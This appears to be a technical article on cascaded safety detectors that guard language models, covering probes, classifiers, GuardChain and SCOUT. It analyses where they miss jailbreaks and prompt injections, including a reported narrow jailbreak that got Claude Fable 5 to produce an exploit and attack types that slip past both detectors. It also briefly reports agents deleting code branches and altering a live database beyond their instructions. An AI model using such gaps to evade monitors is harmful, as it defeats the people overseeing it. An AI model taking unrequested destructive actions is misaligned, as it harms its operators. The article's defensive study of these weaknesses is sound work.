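p = σ(zₜ), where zₜ = a·ψₜ + b and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at that token, a is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns the logit zₜ into a probability, so a logit of 0 gives 50% and a logit of 3 gives 95%. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all the model's layers into one list, because probes that read fewer layers missed more attacks.

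For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

A probe that scores every token can raise a false alarm on a single odd word. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

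z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token in the window has a logit of 8 and the other 15 have logits of −2, the average is about −1.4 and the probability of harm is 20%. Without averaging, the token with a logit of 8 would give a probability of 99.97%. Once the probe is in use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new logit with the previous average. The system then stores only one number instead of the last 16.

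Another problem comes from the training labels. Each label says whether the whole exchange is harmful, but the probe has to give an estimate at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that paragraph, because the same text appears once with each label. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

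loss = Σ ωₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where ωₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE), the usual loss for predicted probabilities, is −log p if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it isn't. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the team set it to 1.

Suppose there are just two positions, one in the harmless opening with an average logit of −4 and one in the later text with 3. The opening gets about 0.1% of the weight and the later text gets 99.9%. If the exchange is harmful, training hardly penalises the probe for finding the opening harmless. If the whole exchange is harmless, nearly all the weight falls on the mistaken 3, so training strongly corrects the false alarm. This asymmetry suits a detector that checks a reply as the model writes it, since one false alarm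 cuts off the rest of the reply.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than the small first-stage model from the earlier cascade and almost matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier. These figures may be too favourable, because an attack counted as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point during the reply, and because the attacks were recorded, so nobody was adapting them to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which would be a serious drawback if it could refuse requests by itself.

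Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and did better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores agreed less closely than those of the two separate classifiers, so combining them could help more. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights on the test data, which would normally make the result look better than it is, but they found that equal weights were close to the best.

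### The production system

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. A fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 classifier then reads the escalated exchanges, and the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The classifier's score therefore doesn't simply replace the probe's. If the probe gives an exchange a logit of 3 and the classifier gives it −4, the combined logit is −0.15, which corresponds to a 46% probability of harm.

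The probe uses almost no compute, so the average is about 0.055 units, compared with 0.433 for the two-model cascade. This 7.9-fold reduction is in line with the roughly 8-fold reduction in the paper. The reduction is about 40-fold compared with the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to compute when it guards Claude Opus 4.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The table compares all four systems. Its ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the counts, assuming vulnerabilities turn up at random at a constant rate.

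| System | Computing cost, old system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 19 (10–32) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 9 (1–32) | 0.038% |
| Two-model cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 9 (3–21) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5 (0.1–28) | 0.050% |

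All four ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the counts which system is safest. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no safer than the old system, a gap that large in their favour would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading both sides of an exchange helps. But Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems, so the campaigns are not fully comparable. The savings in compute are much better established than the gains in security.

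Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. The 0.073% in the table comes from the team's own implementation of the old design, and the drop from that figure is only about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-model cascade both refused slightly less. The team measured the final system in a December 2025 shadow deployment, which scored real traffic without affecting users.

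### Google's cascade for cyberattacks

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe similar work at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes check user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate security work. The results informed the probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

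Google's cascade uses the block, allow or escalate rule. Its first detector is a probe, and its second is a language model prompted to detect the same kind of misuse. Google's probe can clear or refuse an exchange, while Anthropic's first stage can only clear one. Anthropic's system also checks the model's reply, whereas Kramár and colleagues studied only prompts.

The best setting defers 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and has a lower weighted average error than either the probe or Flash alone. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary, non-security traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about 1/50 of its cost. That may describe a setting with fewer deferrals, because sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. An appendix lists the share as about 3% for what appears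 to be the same setting. The error ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the large saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

Long inputs caused the most striking failures. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or among large amounts of code.

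| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
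| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A linear probe that averages over all tokens fails on long prompts because harmless text dilutes the attack. A 500-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt makes up less than 0.06% of the tokens averaged. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh the attack. Kramár and colleagues largely solved this by averaging over ten tokens at a time and using the highest average. Training on long inputs worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

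Anthropic's results don't resolve this problem, because Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their probe tests to 20,000 tokens. The most similar probe in Google's table, a linear probe with a moving average, missed few attacks in long inputs but flagged 13.6% of the harmless ones. That rate would be far too high for a detector that blocks prompts, but it could be acceptable for a first stage that only escalates them, with some extra compute. Anthropic's probe also reads more layers and is trained with a different loss, so it may perform better.

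Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations, which would make probes hard to fool. Google's data give little support for this. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten to disguise them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. They conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic's bounty hunters did adapt to the production system, but they were attacking the probe and classifier together, so their results don't show how well the probe resists attack on its own.

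### Narrow jailbreaks and missing classifiers

Anthropic has since extended its use of classifiers to cyber misuse. Its generally released models come with classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time for prohibited activity such as malware development, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* covers an Amazon report of a jailbreak that led one of those models, Claude Fable 5, to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. The report prompted an export-control directive, and Anthropic later brought the model back with an improved safety classifier. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Fable 5 also has a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so its classifiers can block harmless prompts that they can't clearly classify as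 safe.

In June 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic called the attack "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Such an attack would not have counted in the bounty tests for the weapons classifiers, which required a strategy to work on at least six of the eight questions. That standard suits a danger that requires many detailed answers, such as building a weapon, but it is less informative about cyber misuse, where a single working exploit can do damage.

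A classifier also has to be running to catch anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon filters were missing from platforms where contractors talk to its models. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that this raised real-world risk, but said the discovery made it more likely that other, unknown gaps exist. Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that software bugs can create effective jailbreaks even when the classifiers work.

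Covering more kinds of harm may require more probes. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that running many probes alongside a model adds overhead, because each needs its own full set of weights, and that their classifications are hard to explain.

### Why the first stage needs the same target

A cascade in which only the second stage can refuse is a form of block-on-both, so it can't catch more attacks than its first stage flags. Anthropic's design works because both stages look for the same harm and the first stage's threshold is low enough to miss very little. The first stage is a probe trained using the verdicts of a larger Constitutional Classifier. Harmful exchanges therefore tend to score higher than harmless ones, and the probe can send most harmful exchanges to the second stage while escalating only 5.5% of traffic. The second stage then removes most of the false alarms.

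The first stage can also have a broader target than the second. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system whose first tier only checks whether content relates to biology, and a more compute-intensive model then checks whether it is dangerous. This can work because a request for help with a biological weapon is a request about biology. A topic filter would escalate many harmless questions, which takes extra computing time but doesn't by itself cause refusals.

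A narrow injection detector can't do the same job for jailbreaks, because many jailbreaks contain no injection. In the invented pipeline, the operator could lower the detector's threshold to escalate more jailbreaks, but the ones it missed, such as a fluent role-play request, may look no more like an injection than a harmless message does. If they score like harmless messages, the detector will escalate both at the same rate. Escalating 95% of all jailbreaks would then mean escalating about 95% of harmless requests too, which would save only about 5% of the broad detector's running time.

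## When the cheap stage is confidently wrong

A cascade can miss attacks even when both stages are meant to detect jailbreaks. If the first stage scores an attack as clearly harmless, the pipeline lets it through and the second stage never checks it. These confident misses are most likely when an attack is out-of-distribution, or unlike the first stage's training examples. In tests of GuardChain, an experimental pipeline from 2026, the full chain sometimes did worse than one of its stages alone.

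### GuardChain's three stages and its margin

GuardChain starts with a regex filter that checks for typical injection wording and command-line code in less than a millisecond. Prompts it doesn't block go to a word-frequency classifier, which runs on a CPU. If that classifier has low confidence, Mamba-130M, a small language model running on a GPU, classifies the prompt.

The word-frequency classifier turns a prompt into a list of numbers, one for each word or short string it knows from training. The standard formula for these numbers is

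weight = (occurrences in the prompt) × log(N/n),

where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more. LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, then converts the weights into a score s between 0 and 1. The chain applies the block, allow or escalate rule to this score:

- block if s > 0.65
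- allow if s < 0.35
- escalate to Mamba otherwise

The escalation margin is 0.15, the distance from 0.5 to each cut-off. A prompt that scores 0.4 goes to Mamba, while one that scores 0.1 goes straight to the guarded model.

The margin works only if the classifier gives middling scores to prompts it can't classify reliably, and a word-frequency classifier often doesn't. For example, a simpler classifier might start from a logit of −3 and add to it for every word associated with attacks. A harmful request with none of those words would keep the logit of −3, a score of about 0.05. That score reflects only a lack of evidence of an attack, but the chain uses it as strong evidence that the prompt is harmless.

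### How the chain did on three tests

GuardChain's developers gathered 43,523 different prompts from nine public sources. For the familiar test, they split the prompts at random, so the test attacks came from the same sources as the training attacks. It had 3,168 attacks and 2,756 harmless prompts. For the held-out test, they trained the CPU classifier on four sources and tested it on the other five, which gave 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts. For the disguised test, they altered individual characters in the familiar prompts in ways that change how software reads a word.

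| | Familiar | Disguised | Held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, CPU classifier alone | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.412 |
| F1, regex filter and CPU classifier | 0.909 | 0.942 | 0.435 |
| F1, full chain | 0.911 | 0.942 | 0.573 |
| F1, Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.927 | 0.981 |
| Share of prompts that reached Mamba in the chain | 1.9% | 3.8% | 20.3% |
| Mean time, full chain | 32.8 ms | 39.0 ms | 42.8 ms |
| Mean time, Mamba alone | 24.3 ms | 24.3 ms | 24.3 ms |

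On familiar attacks, the full chain did worse than either classifier alone. On held-out sources, it did better than the CPU classifier but far worse than Mamba.

### What the regex filter cost

The drop from 0.968 to 0.909 on familiar attacks could be due to the regex filter added in the chain, the change in the CPU classifier's threshold, or both. Alone, the classifier flagged prompts that scored above 0.33, which the developers had chosen to maximise F1, but in the chain the margin is centred on 0.5.

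An appendix reports results for the CPU classifier and Mamba together, without the regex filter. With a margin of 0.10 around 0.5, the pair had an F1 of 0.971, compared with 0.970 for the CPU classifier alone. Moving the threshold therefore had almost no effect on F1, and the regex filter probably caused nearly all of the loss.

The number of prompts the filter decided also fits this explanation. The CPU classifier decided 80.4% of familiar prompts and Mamba decided 1.9%, which leaves about 18% for the filter (1,051 of 5,924, according to the appendix on stage flow). If the CPU classifier made as many errors as it did alone, an F1 of 0.909 implies about 410 extra false alarms. About two in five of the prompts the filter blocked would then have been harmless, and it would have blocked 15% of all harmless prompts in the test. The later stages can't correct these errors because blocked prompts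 never reach them.

On held-out sources, the shares of the CPU classifier and Mamba add up to 100%, leaving almost nothing for the filter, which blocked one attack out of 3,196. ProtectAI's trained injection detector did hardly better. Its F1 on this test was 0.004, which corresponds to catching six or seven attacks.

These results are less surprising given what the held-out sources contain. Collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench mostly list plainly worded harmful requests, with no role-play and no attempt to override instructions. The test therefore measures detection of plain harmful requests more than detection of new jailbreak techniques. Such requests contain no injection for a detector to find, and OpenAI's Jailbreak check would be right to let them through. But the developers labelled them as attacks, and an operator may expect the pipeline to stop them.

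### How many attacks never reached Mamba

The F1 scores on held-out sources are hard to interpret because 97% of the prompts are attacks. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.985, slightly better than Mamba. The counts are more informative:

| Arrangement | Attacks caught, of 3,196 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 100 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex filter alone | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Regex filter and CPU classifier | 889 | 3 | 0.435 |
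| Full chain | 1,286 | 7 | 0.573 |
| Mamba alone | about 3,116 | 42 | 0.981 |
| Flag everything | 3,196 | 100 | 0.985 |

The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged nearly everything, including all 100 harmless prompts, yet had an F1 of 0.984. GuardChain's developers counted both of Prompt Guard's labels, "injection" and "jailbreak", as attacks, although Meta had advised using only the jailbreak label on users' messages.

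The developers report that 2,307 attacks, or 72.2%, got such confident harmless scores that they bypassed escalation. Their own results don't support that number. With 889 attacks caught, 2,307 missed and 3 false alarms, the F1 is

2 × 889 ÷ (2 × 889 + 3 + 2,307) = 0.435,

which is the score of the chain without Mamba. So 2,307 is the total number of attacks that the regex filter and the CPU classifier missed, whether confidently or not. Mamba then recovered 397 of them, which it could do only because the CPU classifier had escalated them. This leaves 1,910 misses, and putting that number into the same formula, with 1,286 attacks caught and 7 false alarms, gives the full chain's F1 of 0.573.

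At most 1,910 attacks, or 60%, therefore bypassed Mamba. This is an upper limit because Mamba may have received a few of the 1,910 and missed them. Mamba missed only about 80 attacks when it ran on every input, so at least 1,830, or 57%, were confident misses. The corrected figure is lower than the published one, but more than half of the attacks still never reached the chain's best detector.

### Was Mamba better, or just better prepared?

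Mamba's score on held-out sources may not show that it can detect unfamiliar attacks. The developers used a single trained version of Mamba for all three tests, including the one on familiar sources, so its training data probably came from the random mix of all nine sources. If so, the held-out sources were new to the CPU classifier but not to Mamba.

Training data made a large difference to the other models' scores. Gemma-2B, a larger language model, scored 0.795 on the held-out test after training on the four other sources and 0.997 after training on the random mix. A LightGBM classifier apparently trained on the mix scored 0.991, compared with 0.412 in the main results. Much of Mamba's lead may therefore come from having seen similar prompts, or even some of the same ones, in training. An attack new to both models could also get past Mamba, in which case escalating it wouldn't help.

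The disguised test has a similar problem. In the main results, the CPU classifier has an F1 of 0.948, and the developers conclude that such classifiers are robust to disguised text. In two appendices, however, LightGBM scores only 0.346 on the same test. Most likely, the classifier in the main results was trained on disguised prompts and the one in the appendices only on ordinary ones. An operator can't count on having examples of every disguise, so the lower score is probably a better estimate of how well a classifier would detect a new one.

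### Slower than the GPU model, but cheaper

The full chain was slower than Mamba alone in all three tests, because the CPU-based LightGBM classifier takes about twice as long as Mamba. On familiar prompts the chain averaged 32.8 ms and Mamba 24.3 ms. The chain was faster than LightGBM alone, which took 49.4 ms, but at least part of that apparent gain must come from differences in how the developers ran the tests. They credit the regex filter, which classifies 18% of prompts early, but skipping 18% of the work would reduce the average only to about 41 ms. On held-out sources the filter classified almost nothing, yet the filter and LightGBM together still took only 37.4 ms.

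The chain does save money, though less than its developers estimate. They put the cost per million prompts at $2.77 for the CPU classifier and $6.80 for Mamba. For the held-out test they give a combined cost of $3.58, apparently from this sum:

0.797 × $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80 ≈ $3.58

This charges escalated prompts only for Mamba, although the CPU classifier has to read them first. Including that step, the cost is

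$2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80 = $4.15.

Mamba alone then costs 1.6 times as much as the chain, not 1.9 times as published. On familiar traffic, where few prompts reach Mamba, the same method puts the chain's cost at about $2.41, and Mamba alone costs 2.8 times as much. All these costs are rough because the developers measured times on their own machines, a 32-core server and an A100, but multiplied them by Amazon's prices for smaller machines.

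A faster CPU classifier would save time too. The developers also tested a support vector machine (SVM) that adds up word weights and takes 3.4 ms. With a margin of 0.15, it escalates less than 8% of familiar prompts, so the average time would be at most about 3.4 + 0.08 × 24.3 = 5.3 ms, and the pair would miss fewer than 4% of familiar attacks. On its own, however, the SVM caught only 27% of attacks from held-out sources, so it has the same weakness as LightGBM.

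*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a two-stage detector with a similar speed problem. A word-frequency classifier handles most prompts on a CPU, and a 322-million-parameter model handles the rest on a specialised AI chip. In a live test of 130 prompts, the CPU stage handled 123, but the average delay was 41.63 ms, almost twice the 21.77 ms that the larger model takes by itself. With either pipeline, an operator who cares mainly about delay would do better to run only the stronger model.

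### Why the first stage's confidence can mislead

Several other designs escalate only when the first stage is uncertain, so a confident first verdict ends the check. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) suggests passing uncertain cases from its small model to a version five times as large. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the idea within a single activation probe, which computes the terms that need more compute only while the score stays in a middle band.

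Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, work out what the best possible escalation rule would be. It escalates an input x when

P(second model is right on x) − P(first model is right on x) > c,

where c is the cost of running the second model, expressed in the same units as an error. A margin looks only at the first model's estimate of its own chance of being right. This works well if the second model is about equally accurate on all inputs and the first model's estimates are sound.

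When the first model confidently misses an attack, it greatly overestimates the chance that its verdict is correct. For example, if the CPU classifier gives an attack a score of 0.05, it estimates a 95% chance that "harmless" is correct, so even a perfect second model seems to offer a gain of only 5 percentage points. But because the verdict is wrong, escalating the attack to Mamba would gain 97 points if Mamba has a 97% chance of catching it.

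Uncertainty can also be a poor reason to escalate when the second model is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a general image classifier with one trained mainly on dogs. A rule based on the general classifier's confidence sent the specialist difficult non-dog images, on which it did even worse than the general classifier. A guard pipeline could similarly waste its second stage if, for example, an uncertain injection detector escalated disguised commands to a detector that detects only weapons questions.

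They also trained small networks to predict when the second model would do better. These learned rules beat the simple confidence rule when some image classes were much rarer in training than in the test, but one of them overfitted badly in another experiment. The networks used all of the first model's class probabilities, which contain a lot of information when there are 100 or more classes. A classifier that only separates attacks from harmless text produces just one independent number. If an attack and a harmless greeting both score 0.05, no rule based on that number can escalate one and clear the other.

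GuardChain tested a learned escalation rule that used extra information, including the prompt's length and its share of special characters. On familiar attacks, the rule raised F1 from 0.971 to 0.980 while escalating only 1.1% of prompts. It escalated just 0.4% of disguised attacks, because it had learned from ordinary prompts that the CPU classifier was usually right when confident. Its F1 on those attacks was 0.314, below the 0.387 from a fixed margin of 0.10.

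### Widening the margin

The simplest fix is to escalate a wider range of scores to the heavier detector. On held-out sources, increasing the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the chain's F1 from 0.478 to 0.573, as it caught about 40% of attacks instead of 31%. The average time rose from 39.4 to 42.9 ms. On familiar prompts, the same change added less than a millisecond and made almost no difference to F1. Where most traffic is familiar, a wide margin therefore adds little delay on average and still helps catch unfamiliar attacks.

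The developers tested wider margins on disguised prompts, using CPU classifiers that had apparently not been trained on those prompts. The recall figures below are calculated from the published F1 and precision.

| Margin | LightGBM and Mamba: recall | Prompts escalated | SVM and Mamba: recall | Prompts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21% | 3.6% | 34% | 6.1% |
| 0.15 | 28% | 11.3% | 44% | 19.3% |
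| 0.25 | 35% | 20.0% | 58% | 35.9% |
| 0.35 | 49% | 34.4% | 74% | 54.6% |

At a margin of 0.35, the CPU classifier decides only when its score is below 0.15 or above 0.85. The chain with LightGBM still missed half the attacks, many of which must have scored below 0.15. The SVM did better at every margin, although the two classifiers are almost equally good on familiar prompts. An operator choosing a first stage therefore needs to know how each candidate scores the attacks it misses, as well as how accurate it is on familiar attacks.

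The margin also has to suit the scale of the classifier's scores. When the developers used GuardChain to detect toxic comments, the best threshold for LightGBM was 0.15, and the standard margin escalated 99.5% of the comments, so the CPU stage saved almost no work.

### Recalibrating the scores

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match the actual share of attacks, so about 10% of the texts scoring 0.1 are attacks. Chen measures this with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. On the test set for Chinese legal and compliance questions, the word-frequency classifier had a calibration error of 13.11%, compared with 1.12% for the complete two-stage detector. Chen then chooses the escalation threshold on a separate validation set, with an extra penalty for false alarms and a limit on the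 average delay.

Recalibration helps an operator set a sensible threshold for traffic that resembles the validation set, but it is much less useful for unfamiliar attacks. The usual methods stretch or compress the scores but keep their order, so an attack that scored lower than most harmless prompts will still do so afterwards. The operator could escalate it only by escalating those harmless prompts too.

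Calibration also depends on the mix of traffic. If 1% of the texts scoring 0.05 are attacks today, that score should mean a 1% chance of an attack. If a new kind of attack then appears with the same score, the share might rise to 10%, and the operator won't know until someone labels new examples. Chen's results show that performance can fall on unfamiliar material. On a general Chinese safety benchmark, the word-frequency classifier was right 53.29% of the time. The larger model was right 56.81% of the time after training on legal questions, and about 65% at best when its training also included more general examples. Escalating more of the benchmark questions to the larger model would have corrected few of the errors.

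### Auditing cleared traffic

An operator can find confident misses by sending the stronger detector a random sample of all cleared traffic, including the lowest-scoring inputs, which the margin never escalates. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends running checks for drift after the user has received the reply, so that they add no delay. Such an audit won't stop the attacks it finds, but it can show that the first stage has started to miss some.

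In the invented pipeline with a million requests, the narrow detector clears 994,160, including 950 jailbreaks. A 1% audit of the cleared requests would cover about 9,940, including nine or ten jailbreaks. The broad detector would flag eight or nine of those jailbreaks, along with about 100 harmless requests. A person would therefore need to read only about 110 flagged requests to confirm that the pipeline is missing almost all jailbreaks.

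Rare attacks are much harder to find this way. If the cleared traffic contains only ten attacks, a 1% audit has about a 10% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the operator would have to audit about 26% of the cleared traffic, which would use up much of what the cascade saves. The stronger detector may also miss an attack in the audited sample, so people should read some of the audited requests it clears.

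The attacks an audit finds can then become training examples for the first stage. LightGBM's rise from 0.412 to 0.991 on the held-out test suggests this can work very well, although some test prompts may have been in its training data. New examples help against attacks like those already found, but attackers can change their methods again, so the audit has to continue.

### Sending everything to the stronger detector

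The only way to eliminate the first stage's confident misses is to stop it from clearing any prompts. It could still block prompts that score above 0.65, but the chain would then follow the block-on-either rule, which saves little computation when most traffic is harmless. The low first-stage threshold in Anthropic's cascade is a compromise between clearing nothing and using an ordinary margin.

For GuardChain, running Mamba on every prompt would be faster than the full chain and would have caught 97.5% of the attacks from held-out sources. It would cost $6.80 per million prompts, compared with $4.15 for the chain on that test. The larger drawback is false alarms. Mamba flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts from held-out sources, while the chain flagged seven. Those prompts are unusually difficult because their topics are close to the harmful ones. On familiar harmless prompts, Mamba's false-positive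 rate was about 4%, but even that would mean about 38 false alarms a day among the 960 harmless inputs to the shop's support assistant. An operator who sends all traffic to Mamba would therefore need to add a more accurate detector behind it or raise its threshold, which would cause it to miss some of the attacks.

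## Attacks that pass both detectors

If the strongest detector runs on every input, it also checks the attacks that a lighter detector confidently misses, but some attacks still pass both. A detector can miss an attack because it never receives the text, because it wasn't designed to flag that kind of attack, or because it misclassifies the text. The two detectors can miss the same attack for different reasons.

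### What each detector covers in the support assistant

The table assumes the shop's support assistant runs Prompt Guard 2 on tool results, and OpenAI's Jailbreak check on users' messages and the model's replies. "In scope" means the detector reads the text and is supposed to flag it, though it may fail to.

| Case | Prompt Guard 2 on tool results | Jailbreak check on messages and replies |
|---|---|---|
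| Customer asks where a parcel is (harmless) | Reads the order data and should not flag it | Reads the question and should not flag it |
| Poisoned e-mail | In scope if it tries to override instructions, otherwise out of scope | Not inspected |
| Role-play request | Not inspected | In scope |
| Plainly worded harmful request | Not inspected | Out of scope, because the user disguises nothing |
| Harmful intent spread over several turns | Not inspected | In scope for the last ten turns; earlier turns not inspected |
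| Override attempt late in a long document | Not inspected after 512 tokens, unless the application splits the text | Not inspected |
| Attack in an unfamiliar language | In scope if it is an override attempt in a tool result, but easier to misjudge | In scope if a user types it, but easier to misjudge |
| Damaging database command after an injection | Reads the injected text but not the command | Not inspected |
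| Damaging database command with no injected text | Nothing to find in the tool results | Not inspected |

For each attack in the table, at most one detector is meant to catch it. The operator runs two detectors, but if the jailbreak detector misses the role-play request, Prompt Guard 2 is not meant to catch it.

Improving a detector won't help if it never inspected the text. The operator has to add an inspection point or split long documents. Anthropic advises developers to pass each tool's raw output through a small classifier before the main model reads it. Checking the logs later is a poor substitute. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that once an injection has made an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

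If the attack is out of scope, the operator needs a different detector. Lowering the jailbreak check's threshold is an unreliable way to catch plain harmful requests, because its score measures manipulation. Damaging tool calls with no injected text are also out of scope for both detectors. A weblog post by mbgsec (2026) quotes examples from Anthropic's internal incident log, including two in which nobody had attacked the agent. One agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. OpenAI's injection check could catch such calls because it compares them with the user's goal. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a similar control that Anthropic says stops about 83% of "overeager" actions before they run.

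A new threshold, more training data or a second detector with the same target makes sense only when the attack was in scope and the detector misclassified it. An operator can often find the cause by giving the missed text directly to the detector. If the detector flags it, the pipeline probably never sent the detector that text, or sent only part of it. If the detector doesn't flag it, the operator should check whether its developers intended it to flag such text.

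### Detectors that miss different attacks

Even detectors with the same target can have very different weaknesses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompt-injection detectors in *Send a SCOUT First*, using 450 synthetic inputs, 255 attacks and 195 harmless. They deliberately included many attacks hidden in long, complex material such as web pages, e-mail threads and code. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed, with their own system, SCOUT, in the last row.

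| Detector | Hidden in complex text (146) | Tool misuse (42) | Data theft (41) | Direct override (26) | All attacks | Harmless inputs passed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and pattern rules | 65.1% | 52.4% | 70.7% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 73.3% | 0.1 s |
| DeBERTa classifier | 36.3% | 0% | 9.8% | 7.7% | 23.1% | 67.2% | 9 s |
| PIGuard | 9.6% | 11.9% | 14.6% | 0% | 9.8% | 36.4% | 203 s |
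| GPT-4o as judge | 13.7% | 21.4% | 2.4% | 0% | 11.8% | 97.9% | 656 s |
| SCOUT | 9.6% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0% | 6.3% | 92.8% | 395 s |

The rules did worst on direct overrides, although they search for typical override wording and were run on the right text. These failures are therefore clearly classification errors.

GPT-4o was the best single detector overall but missed 9 of the 42 tool attacks, while the DeBERTa classifier caught all 42. If the two were equally good at catching these attacks, a split of nine to none would happen by chance only about once in 250 tests. The classifier's true miss rate is probably not zero, since a detector that misses up to about 7% of such attacks could still catch all 42 by luck.

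PIGuard missed fewer attacks than GPT-4o overall, but it flagged 124 of the 195 harmless inputs, so its low miss rate is no reason to prefer it for blocking.

An operator could run DeBERTa and GPT-4o together and block any input that either one flags. The published rates imply that the pair would miss at most 21 of the 255 attacks (8.2%), with at most 20 hidden attacks, at most one data theft, and no tool attacks or direct overrides among them. But DeBERTa alone flagged 64 harmless inputs, so the pair would flag at least a third of all harmless inputs. An operator would want to use DeBERTa's verdict on tool attacks without accepting its false alarms on other inputs.

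### Predicting which detector to trust

SCOUT chooses detectors separately for each input. Zhang and colleagues first ran every detector on 400 labelled examples, called anchors, and recorded each verdict and how long it took. For each new input, SCOUT retrieves the ten anchors most similar in structure, such as the type of attack and the kind of document, and ignores the topic.

A language model with 4 billion parameters then reads the detectors' records on the five nearest anchors. For each detector, it predicts whether the verdict on the new input will be correct and how long the detector will take. SCOUT runs only the fast detectors that it expects to be right, all in parallel, and combines their verdicts in a weighted vote:

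v = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if detector i outputs "attack" and 0 if it outputs "harmless". The weight wᵢ is 0.6 times the detector's accuracy on the ten similar anchors plus 0.4 times its accuracy on all 400. SCOUT accepts the vote if v is at least 0.875 or at most 0.125. Otherwise it uses GPT-4o, unless it predicts GPT-4o will be wrong, in which case it keeps the vote. If it rates none of the fast detectors as reliable, it uses GPT-4o directly.

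Suppose two detectors with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 label an input "attack" and one with a weight of 0.5 labels it "harmless". Then v = 1.7 ÷ 2.2 = 0.77, and SCOUT escalates the input to GPT-4o. If SCOUT had predicted that the third detector would be wrong, it would have left that detector out, v would be 1, and SCOUT would block the input without escalating.

With this method, SCOUT missed 16 attacks and GPT-4o alone missed 30. SCOUT flagged 14 harmless inputs and took 395 seconds, while GPT-4o flagged 4 and took 656 seconds. SCOUT still sent 256 of the 450 inputs to GPT-4o, and those calls took up about 94% of its running time. The 450 inputs are harder than most traffic, so an operator might need to send fewer inputs to GPT-4o.

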